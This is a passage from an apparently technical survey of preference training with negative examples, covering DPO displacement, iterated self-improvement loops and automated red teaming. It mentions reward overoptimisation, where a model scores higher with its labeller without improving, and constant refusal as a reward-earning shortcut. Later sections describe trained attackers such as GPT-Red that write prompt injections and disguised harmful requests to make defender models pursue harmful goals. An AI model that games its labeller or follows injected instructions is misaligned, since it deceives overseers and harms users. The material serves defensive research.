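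This explanation favours self-generated failures, which are by definition fairly likely under the model, yet self-generated pairs failed badly in the refusal experiment. The two results are compatible because squeezing depends on how unlikely the rejected reply is, while the refusal problem depends on how similar the two replies are. Pairing a typical harmful answer with a typical refusal, both generated by the model, should largely avoid both problems. Some squeezing may remain, because even a typical reply usually contains a few tokens that were unlikely at their position.

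### Do these explanations hold for a whole training run?

Both explanations describe one training step on one pair, but real training mixes thousands of pairs. When Kim and colleagues trained on many pairs together, updates from one pair affected related replies in others. They suggest that this "semantic spillover" may cause displacement. It may contribute, but the experiments on a single prompt show that displacement can happen without it.

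Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, raise a broader objection. They accept the squeezing effect for a single step but argue that it can be misleading as a description of a full run, in which negative examples interact with positive ones. To test this, they took the replies of the fully trained model as endpoints. They then went back through the training run and measured whether each half of the loss, the one that raises outputs and the one that lowers them, was moving the model towards those endpoints or away from them. The score is the inner product of two gradients:

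$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}^{\top}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the ordinary loss on the final replies, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the half of the training loss under study. A positive score means a small step on that half makes the final replies more likely.

When training used only negative examples, they moved the model steadily towards its final replies. In DPO on existing pairs, the positive half accounted for most of this movement on prompts like those in training. On a different set of prompts, the positive half drove the movement at first while the negative half opposed it, and later the two swapped roles. Removing either half during the phase when it opposed the movement lowered the model's win rate, so the opposition wasn't necessarily harmful.

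In PPO, the negative updates worked against the final replies throughout training and slightly outweighed the positive ones. GRPO was similar, although its overall score fluctuated around zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that negative updates keep other replies available, so the model keeps exploring. That would fit the maths experiments in which training on wrong answers preserved variety.

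The comparison varies both the loss and the data, because the DPO runs used a fixed set of pairs while PPO and GRPO kept sampling fresh outputs. Either could explain the different behaviour. The endpoints are whatever the final model wrote, so a positive score doesn't mean that training was moving towards better replies. The results are a good reason not to predict a whole run from one step, but they don't contradict the calculation for that step.

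Fresh sampling doesn't completely remove the problem either. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes a related effect in GRPO, called "lazy likelihood displacement", and identifies tokens in failed answers that training shouldn't penalise. The resulting method improved the average maths scores of several Qwen models.

### Comparing the remedies

Developers can remove risky pairs, add a term that raises the preferred reply, or weaken the push on the rejected one. The numbers from the start of this section show how the changes to the loss differ. Each row gives the loss before and after the same unwanted change, in which the preferred reply falls from −10 to −12 and the rejected one from −11 to −20:

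| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.403 |
| DPO plus the ordinary loss on the preferred reply, weight 1 | 10.693 | 12.403 |
| DPO-Shift, rejected reply weighted at 0.75 | 0.693 | 0.484 |
| Bounded DPO, equal mixture | 0.693 | 0.761 |

Adding the ordinary loss makes the change count as a deterioration only if the loss has enough weight, which in this example means more than about 0.145. Cho and colleagues found something similar when they plotted the loss for an invented pair. Weights of 0.01 and 0.1 didn't fix DPO, 1 did, and 10 pulled the model far from the reference. But even with a weight of 1, the added term is 20 times as strong as DPO's own push on the preferred reply at the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$. In their long run on a small dataset, it drove the probability of the preferred replies towards 100%, and the model drifted a long way from its starting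 point.

Their alternative, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected reply's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, p(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture can't fall below half its starting value. Lowering the rejected reply's probability can therefore widen the gap by at most log 2, or about 0.69, and any further improvement has to come from raising the preferred reply's probability. For a single pair, if every step lowers the loss, the preferred reply keeps at least half its original probability.

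They compared these losses on Qwen2.5 models, along with DPOP, which adds a penalty whenever the preferred reply falls below its starting probability. Higher is better:

| Loss | Following instructions, 0.5B model | Following instructions, 7B model | School maths, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO plus ordinary loss | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
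| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO came first in every test, but it beat the runner-up by less than a point each time, and each figure comes from a single run. None of these tests measures safety. DPO itself scored higher than its starting model in the 0.5B instruction test, so displacement can be fairly harmless in ordinary use.

DPO-Shift weakens the push on the rejected reply by multiplying its log-ratio by a number below 1. In the worked example, this reduces the reward for the unwanted change but doesn't reverse it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues show that a smaller multiplier tends to make the preferred reply more probable but narrows the gap between the two replies. For 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs, raising the probability of one reply also tended to raise that of the other, so a weaker push on the rejected reply would make the preferred one more probable. For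 the remaining pairs it would do the opposite. The researchers recommend a multiplier close to 1 and report better results than DPO on tests of conversation.

They also found pairs in UltraFeedback that should not have been included. In one, both replies are just the word "Female." Identical replies have no effect on DPO training, because raising the probability of one cancels out lowering the probability of the other. Near-copies are riskier. In one such pair, the preferred reply adds little more than a phrase identifying someone as the protagonist.

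Only one of these comparisons tests whether a remedy restores refusals. Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of their pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and refusal rates rose above their starting level instead of falling. Training on the full dataset with the ordinary loss added also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well as keeping 5%, but refusals dropped again when they kept more.

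Discarding at least 85% of the data is a major drawback. The test also counted only refusals, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, so a developer with a reliable labeller might get much of the benefit by dropping every pair whose replies share a label, without computing any embeddings.

Some researchers object to filtering. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs of similar replies may still contain useful local information, even if a loss based on the gap handles them badly. It treats these pairs as noisy comparisons instead of training on them directly. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also worry about losing information, and prefer to reweight both replies. They estimate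 how well a model understands a reply by how much the prompt reduces its uncertainty about the reply's tokens. They then give less weight to the reply the model understands better and more to the other.

To test the idea behind this, they split 20,000 safety pairs into a balanced half, where these estimates were closer for the two replies, and an unbalanced half, where they were further apart. Mistral-7B had the wider gap between preferred and rejected replies after training on the unbalanced half, but it did better on both safety benchmarks, by 1.3 and 4 points, after training on the balanced half. Like the worked example, this result shows that a growing gap is a poor guide to safety.

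Their method doesn't always weaken the push against the rejected reply. On unsafe prompts, the models tended to understand the safe reply better, so the method would usually push harder against the unsafe one, which is the opposite of what DPO-Shift does. Their method addresses overfitting while DPO-Shift addresses displacement, and a fixed rule for weakening negative examples may not suit both. Wang and colleagues instead changed the weight during a DPO run, moving gradually from positive to negative training, and this beat standard DPO in their tests of general helpfulness.

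To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland trained the model with the ordinary loss on both the preferred and the rejected replies before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began to push them down. The model was slightly worse before DPO, but after four passes of DPO it beat a model trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons when judged by ChatGPT and 60% when judged by Claude. This method makes sense when the rejected replies are just less good than the preferred ones, as many in their datasets were, but in safety training it would start by teaching the model to give harmful answers.

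## What goes wrong when the loop is repeated?

Repeating the loop often helps for two to four rounds, and then the gains shrink or reverse. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model to rewrite formal mathematical proofs, using preference data built from the model's own attempts. The proofs got shorter and more modular until the third round, but later rounds either didn't improve them or made them worse. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trains a model to write spreadsheet formulas. On test data from a source not used in training, the share of its formulas that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds and then stayed at about 69%.

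Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran several kinds of loop on the same Llama model with 8 billion weights. This table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's replies to those of an early GPT-4 version, in per cent. The model started at 5.96:

| Loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 6.71 | 7.33 | 6.96 | 5.59 |
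| SPIN | 5.28 | 4.72 | 4.72 | 6.83 |
| Self-Rewarding | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| Self-Rewarding with old rejected replies | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 |

In rejection sampling, the model scores its own replies and trains on the best ones with the ordinary loss. SPIN uses DPO to train the model to prefer a reference reply from a dataset over its own. In Self-Rewarding, the model scores its own replies, and DPO trains it to prefer the best over the worst. This last loop usually takes the worst reply from the original model instead of the current one.

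At least four problems can stop a repeated loop from improving the model. The model may overfit the prompts, learn from the labeller's mistakes, or learn to please the labeller without getting better, or its good and bad outputs may become too similar to learn from. These problems can look the same on a graph but need different remedies.

### Overfitting to the prompts

The CRINGE loop reuses the same prompts in every round, so the model may learn replies that suit those prompts and little else. The best hint of this comes from Adolphs and colleagues' test on open-domain conversation. They used BlenderBot 2, a model with 2.7 billion weights that searches the internet before it replies, and FITS, a dataset of about 22,000 conversations between people and chatbots in which the people marked each chatbot reply as good or bad.

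The results include perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human replies, so lower is better. A perplexity of 9.6 means the model gives the tokens of those replies a geometric mean probability of 1 in 9.6.

| Test conversations | F1, human labels only | F1, after one round | Perplexity, human labels only | Perplexity, after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics seen in training | 17.5 | 18.0 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
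| New topics | 18.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 11.6 |

Training on the chatbot's own labelled replies therefore helped on familiar topics and hurt on new ones. Adolphs and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason but say the result needs more analysis. F1 on new topics fell only slightly, and the model still did much better on them than the original chatbot, which scored 15.3.

Perplexity supports their suggestion, since it rose by 21% on new topics and by only 9% on familiar ones. The rise on both shows that the model had also moved away from human wording in general, as expected after training on its own replies as positive examples.

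A loop can also overfit the easiest prompts. *Better, Faster* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on its own correct answers to medical exam questions for five rounds. With two standard methods, accuracy rose and then fell, possibly because easy questions supplied too many of the correct answers. A version that collected more answers to hard questions kept improving, though by less each round. In a loop that trains on failures, most negative examples would instead come from the prompts on which the model fails most often.

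Reused prompts can't explain every decline. The rejection sampling loop in the table above ended below its starting point, even though each round used new questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting too, but the model was also trained on those of its own replies that it had scored highest, so any fault it scored highly could have become more common.

### Labeller errors

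A labeller that works well at first can become unreliable because the model improves. Suppose that it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs, and that each round produces 4,000 samples:

| | Failure rate 5% | Failure rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 200 | 20 |
| Real failures flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Good outputs flagged by mistake | 76 | 80 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are real failures | 70% | 18% |

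The labeller hasn't changed, but most of its flags are now wrong. With $f$ for the failure rate, $r$ for the share of failures caught and $e$ for the share of good outputs wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{r f}{r f + e(1-f)}$$

In this example, fewer than half of the flagged outputs are real failures once the failure rate drops below about 2.2%. To keep that share at 70% when failures become ten times rarer, the developer needs a labeller that wrongly flags about a tenth as many good outputs.

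The positive examples get cleaner at the same time. About 1 in 190 of the outputs that pass is a missed failure when the failure rate is 5%, compared with about 1 in 2,000 when it is 0.5%. The labeller's mistakes therefore increasingly affect the part of the loss that lowers the probability of outputs. If the loop pairs each flagged output with one that passed, about four in five pairs will contain two good outputs at a 0.5% failure rate. Training on such similar pairs can make both outputs less likely, as in the refusal experiments.

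The wrong flags probably cluster in certain topics. A safety classifier is more likely to flag a sensible reply about medicines or weapons than one about gardening, so repeated training would keep pushing the model away from the same kinds of good reply. CRINGE also keeps every labelled output in the dataset, so a wrong label from the first round remains in later rounds.

Spreadsheet formulas give a real example because a program can run them and check the result. In *FormulaSPIN*, 71.4% of the model's formulas initially matched the reference exactly, while 83.9% gave the right result. If a labeller had rejected every formula that differed from the reference, about 44% of its rejections would have been wrong. By the end of training, exact matches had risen to 76.1% and right results to 88.3%, and 51% of the rejections would have been wrong.

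### When good and bad outputs grow alike

Self-Rewarding always trains on the best and worst of the model's replies, and as the model improves, its worst replies improve too. Wang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from each round. Over four rounds, the average difference in score between the preferred and the rejected reply shrank to a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two replies also became more similar.

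They connect this similarity to the DPO gradient, which contains the difference between an ordinary step on the preferred reply and one on the rejected reply. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two replies, they show that

$$\left\| \nabla \log p(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log p(y_l \mid x) \right\| \le C\, \| h_w - h_l \|$$

As the representations converge, the right-hand side goes to zero and the training signal disappears. However, $C$ can differ for every pair, so this argument holds only if $C$ doesn't grow as the representations get closer.

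Ordinary Self-Rewarding kept improving in the results of Wang, Wang and colleagues, although weaker contrast may have slowed it down. Its win rate was still rising in the fourth round, while its scores on two other benchmarks fell slightly, in one case by less than the margin of error. This is a much milder effect than the training collapse that the paper attributes to the vanishing gradient.

One remedy is to keep the rejected replies bad. The model being trained and the original model each write seven replies to a question, and the current model scores them all. The rejected reply is the original model's worst one if it scores lower than the current model's worst. This change alone raised the final win rate from 19.69% to 29.06%. The full method also trains a temporary model in each round and uses its best replies as the preferred ones when they score higher than the current model's best.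 It reached 29.44% after two rounds, using about as much computation as four rounds of ordinary Self-Rewarding. *DRIFT* (2025) also keeps a contrast between preferred and rejected replies, but it uses replies that real users were unhappy with as the rejected ones and samples new preferred replies from the current model.

These results don't necessarily contradict the case for fresh failures, because the two loops have different aims. Self-Rewarding is meant to improve replies in general, and a much worse reply is a useful comparison for that. A developer who wants to remove a specific fault needs examples of the fault as it occurs now. If neither reply in a fresh pair contains the fault, the lack of contrast is partly a sign of success, and reusing old failures may only teach the model to avoid something it has already stopped doing.

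### SPIN and its stagnation

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, does without a labeller by treating everything the model writes as a negative example. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced the method. In each round, the model answers prompts for which the dataset already contains a trusted reply, usually described as human-written. Training then widens the gap between that reply $y$ and the model's own reply $y'$:

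$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model at the start of the round, which also generated $y'$. This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and a reference model that changes every round.

The method worked well at first. The original experiments used 50,000 synthetic examples to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. After one round, the model did about as well as one trained with DPO on 62,000 new examples, and after two rounds it did better than the DPO model on most of the benchmarks.

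Unusually, SPIN's negative examples don't single out any fault. In the earlier four-token example, the model writes "love" 57% of the time, and a reversed step on those samples lowers its logit by 0.43. On the other 43% of samples, the reversed steps on other tokens raise it by 0.57. These changes cancel out on average, as they do for every other token. At the start of a round, SPIN's average push therefore comes entirely from the trusted replies, as in ordinary training. The negative examples start to matter once the model has changed, when they push it further away from its previous version. The changes don't cancel out this way if a labeller flags only the bad outputs.

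In later experiments, SPIN soon stopped working. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPIN's average score on a set of public benchmarks peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. In the table at the start of this section, SPIN was below its starting point for three rounds and slightly above it after the fourth. All of these results come from researchers proposing an alternative to SPIN, who may not have tuned it as carefully as their own methods.

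The papers disagree about the cause. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that if the model's reply is identical to the trusted one, the two terms in the loss cancel and the pair has no effect on training. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) gives the same explanation. This explanation fits short outputs such as spreadsheet formulas, where about three quarters of the model's answers matched the reference exactly, but it is less convincing for long replies, which hardly ever match word for word.

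In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) found evidence that a conversational model can stop changing while it is still far from its target. They compared the log-probabilities of Zephyr's outputs from one SPIN round to the next. These hardly changed after the first round, but remained far from those of the trusted replies.

Yang, Le and colleagues think the gap between the two kinds of reply was already so large that the loss had little left to correct. The formula only partly supports this, because the loss measures the change since the start of the round, so every pair begins each round with a weight of one half, however large the original gap. The weight could still fade quickly if the model can easily tell the two replies apart.

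They also found many wrong labels. According to GPT-4o-mini, about 30% of the model's replies in each round were at least as good as the trusted ones that SPIN taught it to prefer. One prompt asked for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. The trusted reply was a refusal on the grounds that its writer couldn't buy clothes, while the model described a comfortable blue blouse. Whether a label is wrong depends on what the developer wants to correct. Most people would find the model's reply more useful, but a labeller checking for honesty might object that the model had never bought a blouse.

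The proposed replacements match these diagnoses. Yang, Le and colleagues let a stronger model decide which reply is better, and they add noise to the reference model to narrow the gap. Wang, Chen and colleagues score the two replies separately, which in its simplest form gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r) - \log \sigma(-r'), \qquad r = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}, \quad r' = \log \frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}$$

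If the two replies are identical, $r$ and $r'$ are equal and the loss is lowest when both are zero. A matching pair therefore keeps the model from drifting, whereas in SPIN it has no influence. In experiments, this version kept its gains over the rounds in which SPIN got worse.

### Overoptimisation

The example with 4,000 samples assumed the labeller always catches 90% of failures, but that share can fall as training goes on. Suppose the 10% it misses are all of one kind, such as contradictions about dates. At a failure rate of 5%, these make up 0.5% of all outputs. If training removes every failure the labeller can detect, the model still contradicts itself about dates 0.5% of the time, and the labeller now catches none of its failures. If outputs the labeller passes become positive examples, training may make these contradictions more common.

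Repeating the loop can lead to overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the labeller's score while true quality stalls or falls. *BideDPO* (2025), which trains an image generator, may be an example. Its results improved for three rounds but fell slightly in the fourth, and the paper suggests that the model had begun to fit the quirks of its automatic scorer.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether retraining the labeller helps. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on human preferences and then trains a language model to score highly on it. The researchers measured true quality with a reward model of 7 billion weights, which was cheaper than using people. The reward models used in training were about a hundred times smaller, and the language model had 410 million weights.

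Each of the four rounds had three steps:

1. The latest language model wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model picked the better one.
2. They trained a new small reward model on these preferences.
3. They trained the language model with PPO to score highly on the small reward model.

In the first round, true quality collapsed once the language model reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, it remained above zero even at large divergences. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the large one's narrowed each round, because each new reward model had trained on outputs that the previous one had scored too highly. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

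In this experiment, repeating the loop made overoptimisation less severe, but the improvement depended on new judgements from the trusted source in every round. CRINGE's classifier is fixed, so it isn't corrected in this way. Wolf and colleagues also measured general quality in a very small model, so their results don't show how many rounds a safety classifier would need.

### A theory of steady improvement

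*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach a more optimistic conclusion. It proves that in a loop where the model scores its own outputs, the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. However, the proof depends on a specific reward, the log-probability the model gives to its own reply.

With $y^*_T$ for the final model's most likely reply to a prompt after $T$ rounds, the theorem limits the share of prompts on which the model gives this reply a probability of $1 - \delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

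$$\frac{c^{-1/2} + q^{\,T-1}\, \kappa_0^{1/2}}{\gamma\, \delta\, n^{1/2}}, \qquad q = \left(1 + \sqrt{cn}\right)^{-1/2}$$

The number of samples per round is $n$, and $q$ is the factor by which each further round shrinks the effect of the starting model. The starting model enters through $\kappa_0$, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely reply. The theorem assumes that:

- the ideal model for the training objective is one that training can reach;
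- in every round and for every prompt, the most likely reply has a probability of at least $c$;
- its log-probability is always ahead of the runner-up's by at least $\gamma$;
- the penalty for moving away from the previous model is small.

Suppose the most likely reply starts with a probability of 1% on every prompt, so $\kappa_0$ is 100, and suppose $c$ is 0.01 and $n$ is 10,000. The second term in the numerator is then 10 after one round, 3.0 after two, 0.9 after three and 0.3 after four, while the first term stays at 10. Nearly all the improvement comes in the first three rounds, which resembles the plateaus in the experiments.

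But the theorem guarantees only that the model becomes confident in its most likely reply. Suppose that a chatbot gives a contradictory reply 60% of the time and a consistent one 40% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ in the earlier formula for the ideal model, rewarding log-probability squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The probability of the contradictory reply rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, which counts as success under the theorem. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds don't aim to match any outside preference.

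The assumption about $c$ is also unrealistic for conversation. If the most likely reply has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole reply has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. With 10,000 samples, each round would reduce the effect of the starting model by only about 0.1%. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the failures described above. It describes a loop without an outside labeller, in which the goal is to make the model more confident.

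Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, study a loop in which the model trains only on outputs that pass an outside check. Better models pass more often and so get more training data, which sustains the improvement until it levels off. A loop that trains on failures lacks this advantage, because a better model produces fewer of them.

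### Which remedy fits which problem?

Fresh prompts are the natural way to reduce overfitting to the old ones, and they may explain part of the gain from Xu and colleagues' extra round. But they don't correct a faulty labeller, and may even expose more of its faults, since it has to judge unfamiliar situations.

Correcting labeller errors requires a more accurate labeller or a second check. In the example with a 0.5% failure rate, the labeller flagged about 98 of the 4,000 outputs, few enough for a person to review. An independent second labeller with the same error rates would confirm about 16 of the 18 real failures and only 2 of the 80 false flags, so 91% of the remaining flags would be right. Real classifiers often make the same mistakes as each other, so the true figure would probably be lower. Wang, Wang and colleagues also tried separate judge models in place of self-scoring. A judge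 with 6 billion weights did about as well, and one with 13 billion did clearly better.

To limit overoptimisation, the labeller has to learn from the model's latest outputs without forgetting the earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far, rather than on only the latest preferences or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. CRINGE instead keeps the old data in the chatbot's own training set. The original human labels limit the influence of the classifier's mistakes, but they didn't prevent the decline on new topics in FITS.

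Restarting each round from the base model was the safest choice in the same experiments. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model, it couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights worked better than continuing from the latest model, but not as well as a full restart.

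Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that restarts also limit drift in a model's personality. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then ran repeated rounds of DPO with the latest model's replies as preferred and the original model's as rejected. These two traits grew stronger when each round continued from the latest weights, in some runs until they were extreme, but mostly didn't grow when each round restarted from the original model. The exception was a setting with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, where the growth stopped after the second round.

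The same problem could affect the remedy for vanishing contrast, which takes preferred replies from the new model and rejected ones from the original, then continues training from the latest weights. This is close to the procedure that made traits grow. Wang, Wang and colleagues score the replies first, which should filter out some unwanted traits, but any trait that distinguishes new replies from old ones and doesn't lower the score could still grow. Over their two rounds, the average reply got 56% longer. The win rate also rose on a version of the benchmark that corrects for length, so longer replies don't explain the whole improvement.

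Early stopping can limit all four problems if the developer's test can detect them. In FITS, F1 on the validation conversations rose from 17.2 to 17.3 in the extra round, so a developer who relied on it would have kept the model that did worse on new topics. The test prompts need to differ from those in training, and the score shouldn't come from the labeller used in the loop. Different qualities can also peak in different rounds. *ImProver 2* kept its second-round model for one measure and its third-round model for two others. A developer who can release only one chatbot has to choose one round, even if it isn't the best for every quality.

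## How are new failures found once ordinary prompts stop producing them?

A successful training loop eventually runs out of failures on its own prompts, but the model may still fail on others. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The model gave harmful replies to 2.2% of plainly worded harmful requests in one test, 16.9% of disguised requests in the same test, and 74.2% of disguised requests in another.

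Developers call the search for such prompts red teaming. People can do it, and so can programs such as He and Glass's search algorithm or A3. Liu and colleagues go further by training an attacker model to write prompts that make a defender model fail, while the defender learns to withstand them. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find different prompts, which should keep up the supply of negative examples.

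### One cycle of attack and defence

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles:

1. As attacker, the model receives a seed prompt, which is either a plain harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it. It rewrites the harmful kind to look innocent and the harmless kind to look suspicious.
2. As defender, it replies to the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
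3. A classifier decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights using the rewards of both roles.

The main reward has one part for harm and one for refusals. If each part is worth one point, the most important cases come out like this:

| Rewritten prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
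|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer, no refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Training compares each reward with the average for the same role, so a harmful answer becomes an on-policy negative example for the defender.

Half of the seeds are harmless, which keeps the defender from refusing everything. With these rewards, a defender that always refuses averages +1, while one that gets every case right averages +2. If all the prompts were harmful, constant refusal would earn the maximum. The attacker also gets a bonus when the classifier puts the rewritten prompt in the same category as its seed, which discourages it from upsetting the balance by turning harmless seeds harmful or the reverse.

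*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives its defender −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful. A refusal therefore never earns the highest reward when there is a safe way to help, whereas Self-RedTeam gives its highest reward for refusing a harmful prompt.

This scheme needs a labeller to tell the three kinds of reply apart, so Tan and colleagues train one alongside the attacker and defender, using majority votes from several other models as labels. Accuracy on a test set rose from 48.2% to only 56.2% for a labeller with 4 billion weights, and from 97.0% to 98.2% for one with 14 billion. Tan and colleagues warn that the loop may amplify the labeller's errors.

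### Keeping the attacker from repeating itself

An attacker that finds one successful kind of prompt is rewarded for repeating it, and the defender then learns to resist only that kind. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. When the defender was trained too, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, presumably because each one stopped working as the defender learned to resist it.

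Training against a changing defender doesn't always keep attacks varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attacker and defender models against each other with GRPO, and the attacks still tended to lose their variety. Two recent preventive techniques didn't fix this.

Tan and colleagues add a penalty for prompts that resemble earlier successful ones, in wording or in meaning. They tested its effect by training attackers with and without the penalty, and with and without joint training. A higher diversity score means more varied prompts, and the last two columns show how often attacks succeeded against two different models:

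| Attacker's training | Diversity | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Joint training only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Joint training increased variety more than the penalty did, even though the diversity score uses the same similarity measures as the penalty. The least varied attacker was the most successful against the weaker defender and almost useless against the stronger one, so a high success rate against one defender is weak evidence of how good an attacker is.

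Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, object that an attacker can satisfy a similarity penalty by changing its wording while keeping the same strategy. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of risk and 10 styles, and give a bonus for attacks in cells that the stored attacks rarely cover. An attack in the emptiest cell gets the full bonus, and one in a crowded cell may get none. The attacker declares which cell its prompt belongs to, so the bonus depends on the accuracy of those declarations, which Yu and colleagues check after training.

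The attacker can also stop succeeding. If all its attempts on a request fail equally badly, they give GRPO no training signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone first, so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start.

### Joint training compared with fixed attacks

Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct jointly and another only as a defender, against a fixed collection of attacks. Both copies also trained with the ordinary loss on replies the original model had written, to preserve its conversational quality. The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful requests in four test sets that drew a harmful reply:

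| Test set | Original model | Fixed attacks | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

Joint training did clearly better on two of the sets, somewhat better on HarmBench and no better on DAN. The defenders trained on fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful responses to their training prompts, so further training on those prompts had little effect. The jointly trained model complied with slightly fewer disguised harmless requests, 96.9% compared with 98.8% for the other copy.

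The WildJailbreak result is the least independent, because the training seeds came from the same dataset, although the seeds were plain requests and the test requests were disguised. Liu and colleagues also tested three automated attack methods that were not used in training and that adapt their prompts to the model under attack. Against the 14-billion-weight model, training reduced the success rate of one method from 21.8% to 10.8% and of another from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third method, which attacks over several turns, succeeded 76% of the time before training and 66% after. Self-RedTeam's own attacks consist of a single prompt, which may explain why the training helped less against this method.

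These three tests compare the trained model only with the original, so they show that the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but not that joint training carried over better than training on fixed attacks.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used the same idea on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI then trained with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI keeps the attacker for internal use. It mostly looks for prompt injections, placed either in material the defender reads while working, such as web pages and emails, or in messages that try to override a developer's instructions.

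In a typical cycle, the defender is working on a task, and GPT-Red gets a harmful goal and one place where it may insert text. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, but earns nothing for attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Requiring it to complete the task serves the same purpose as Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds, since a defender that stops working doesn't earn the full reward.

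In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model trained jointly with the defender. Defenders facing the jointly trained attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests, which supports Liu and colleagues' result.

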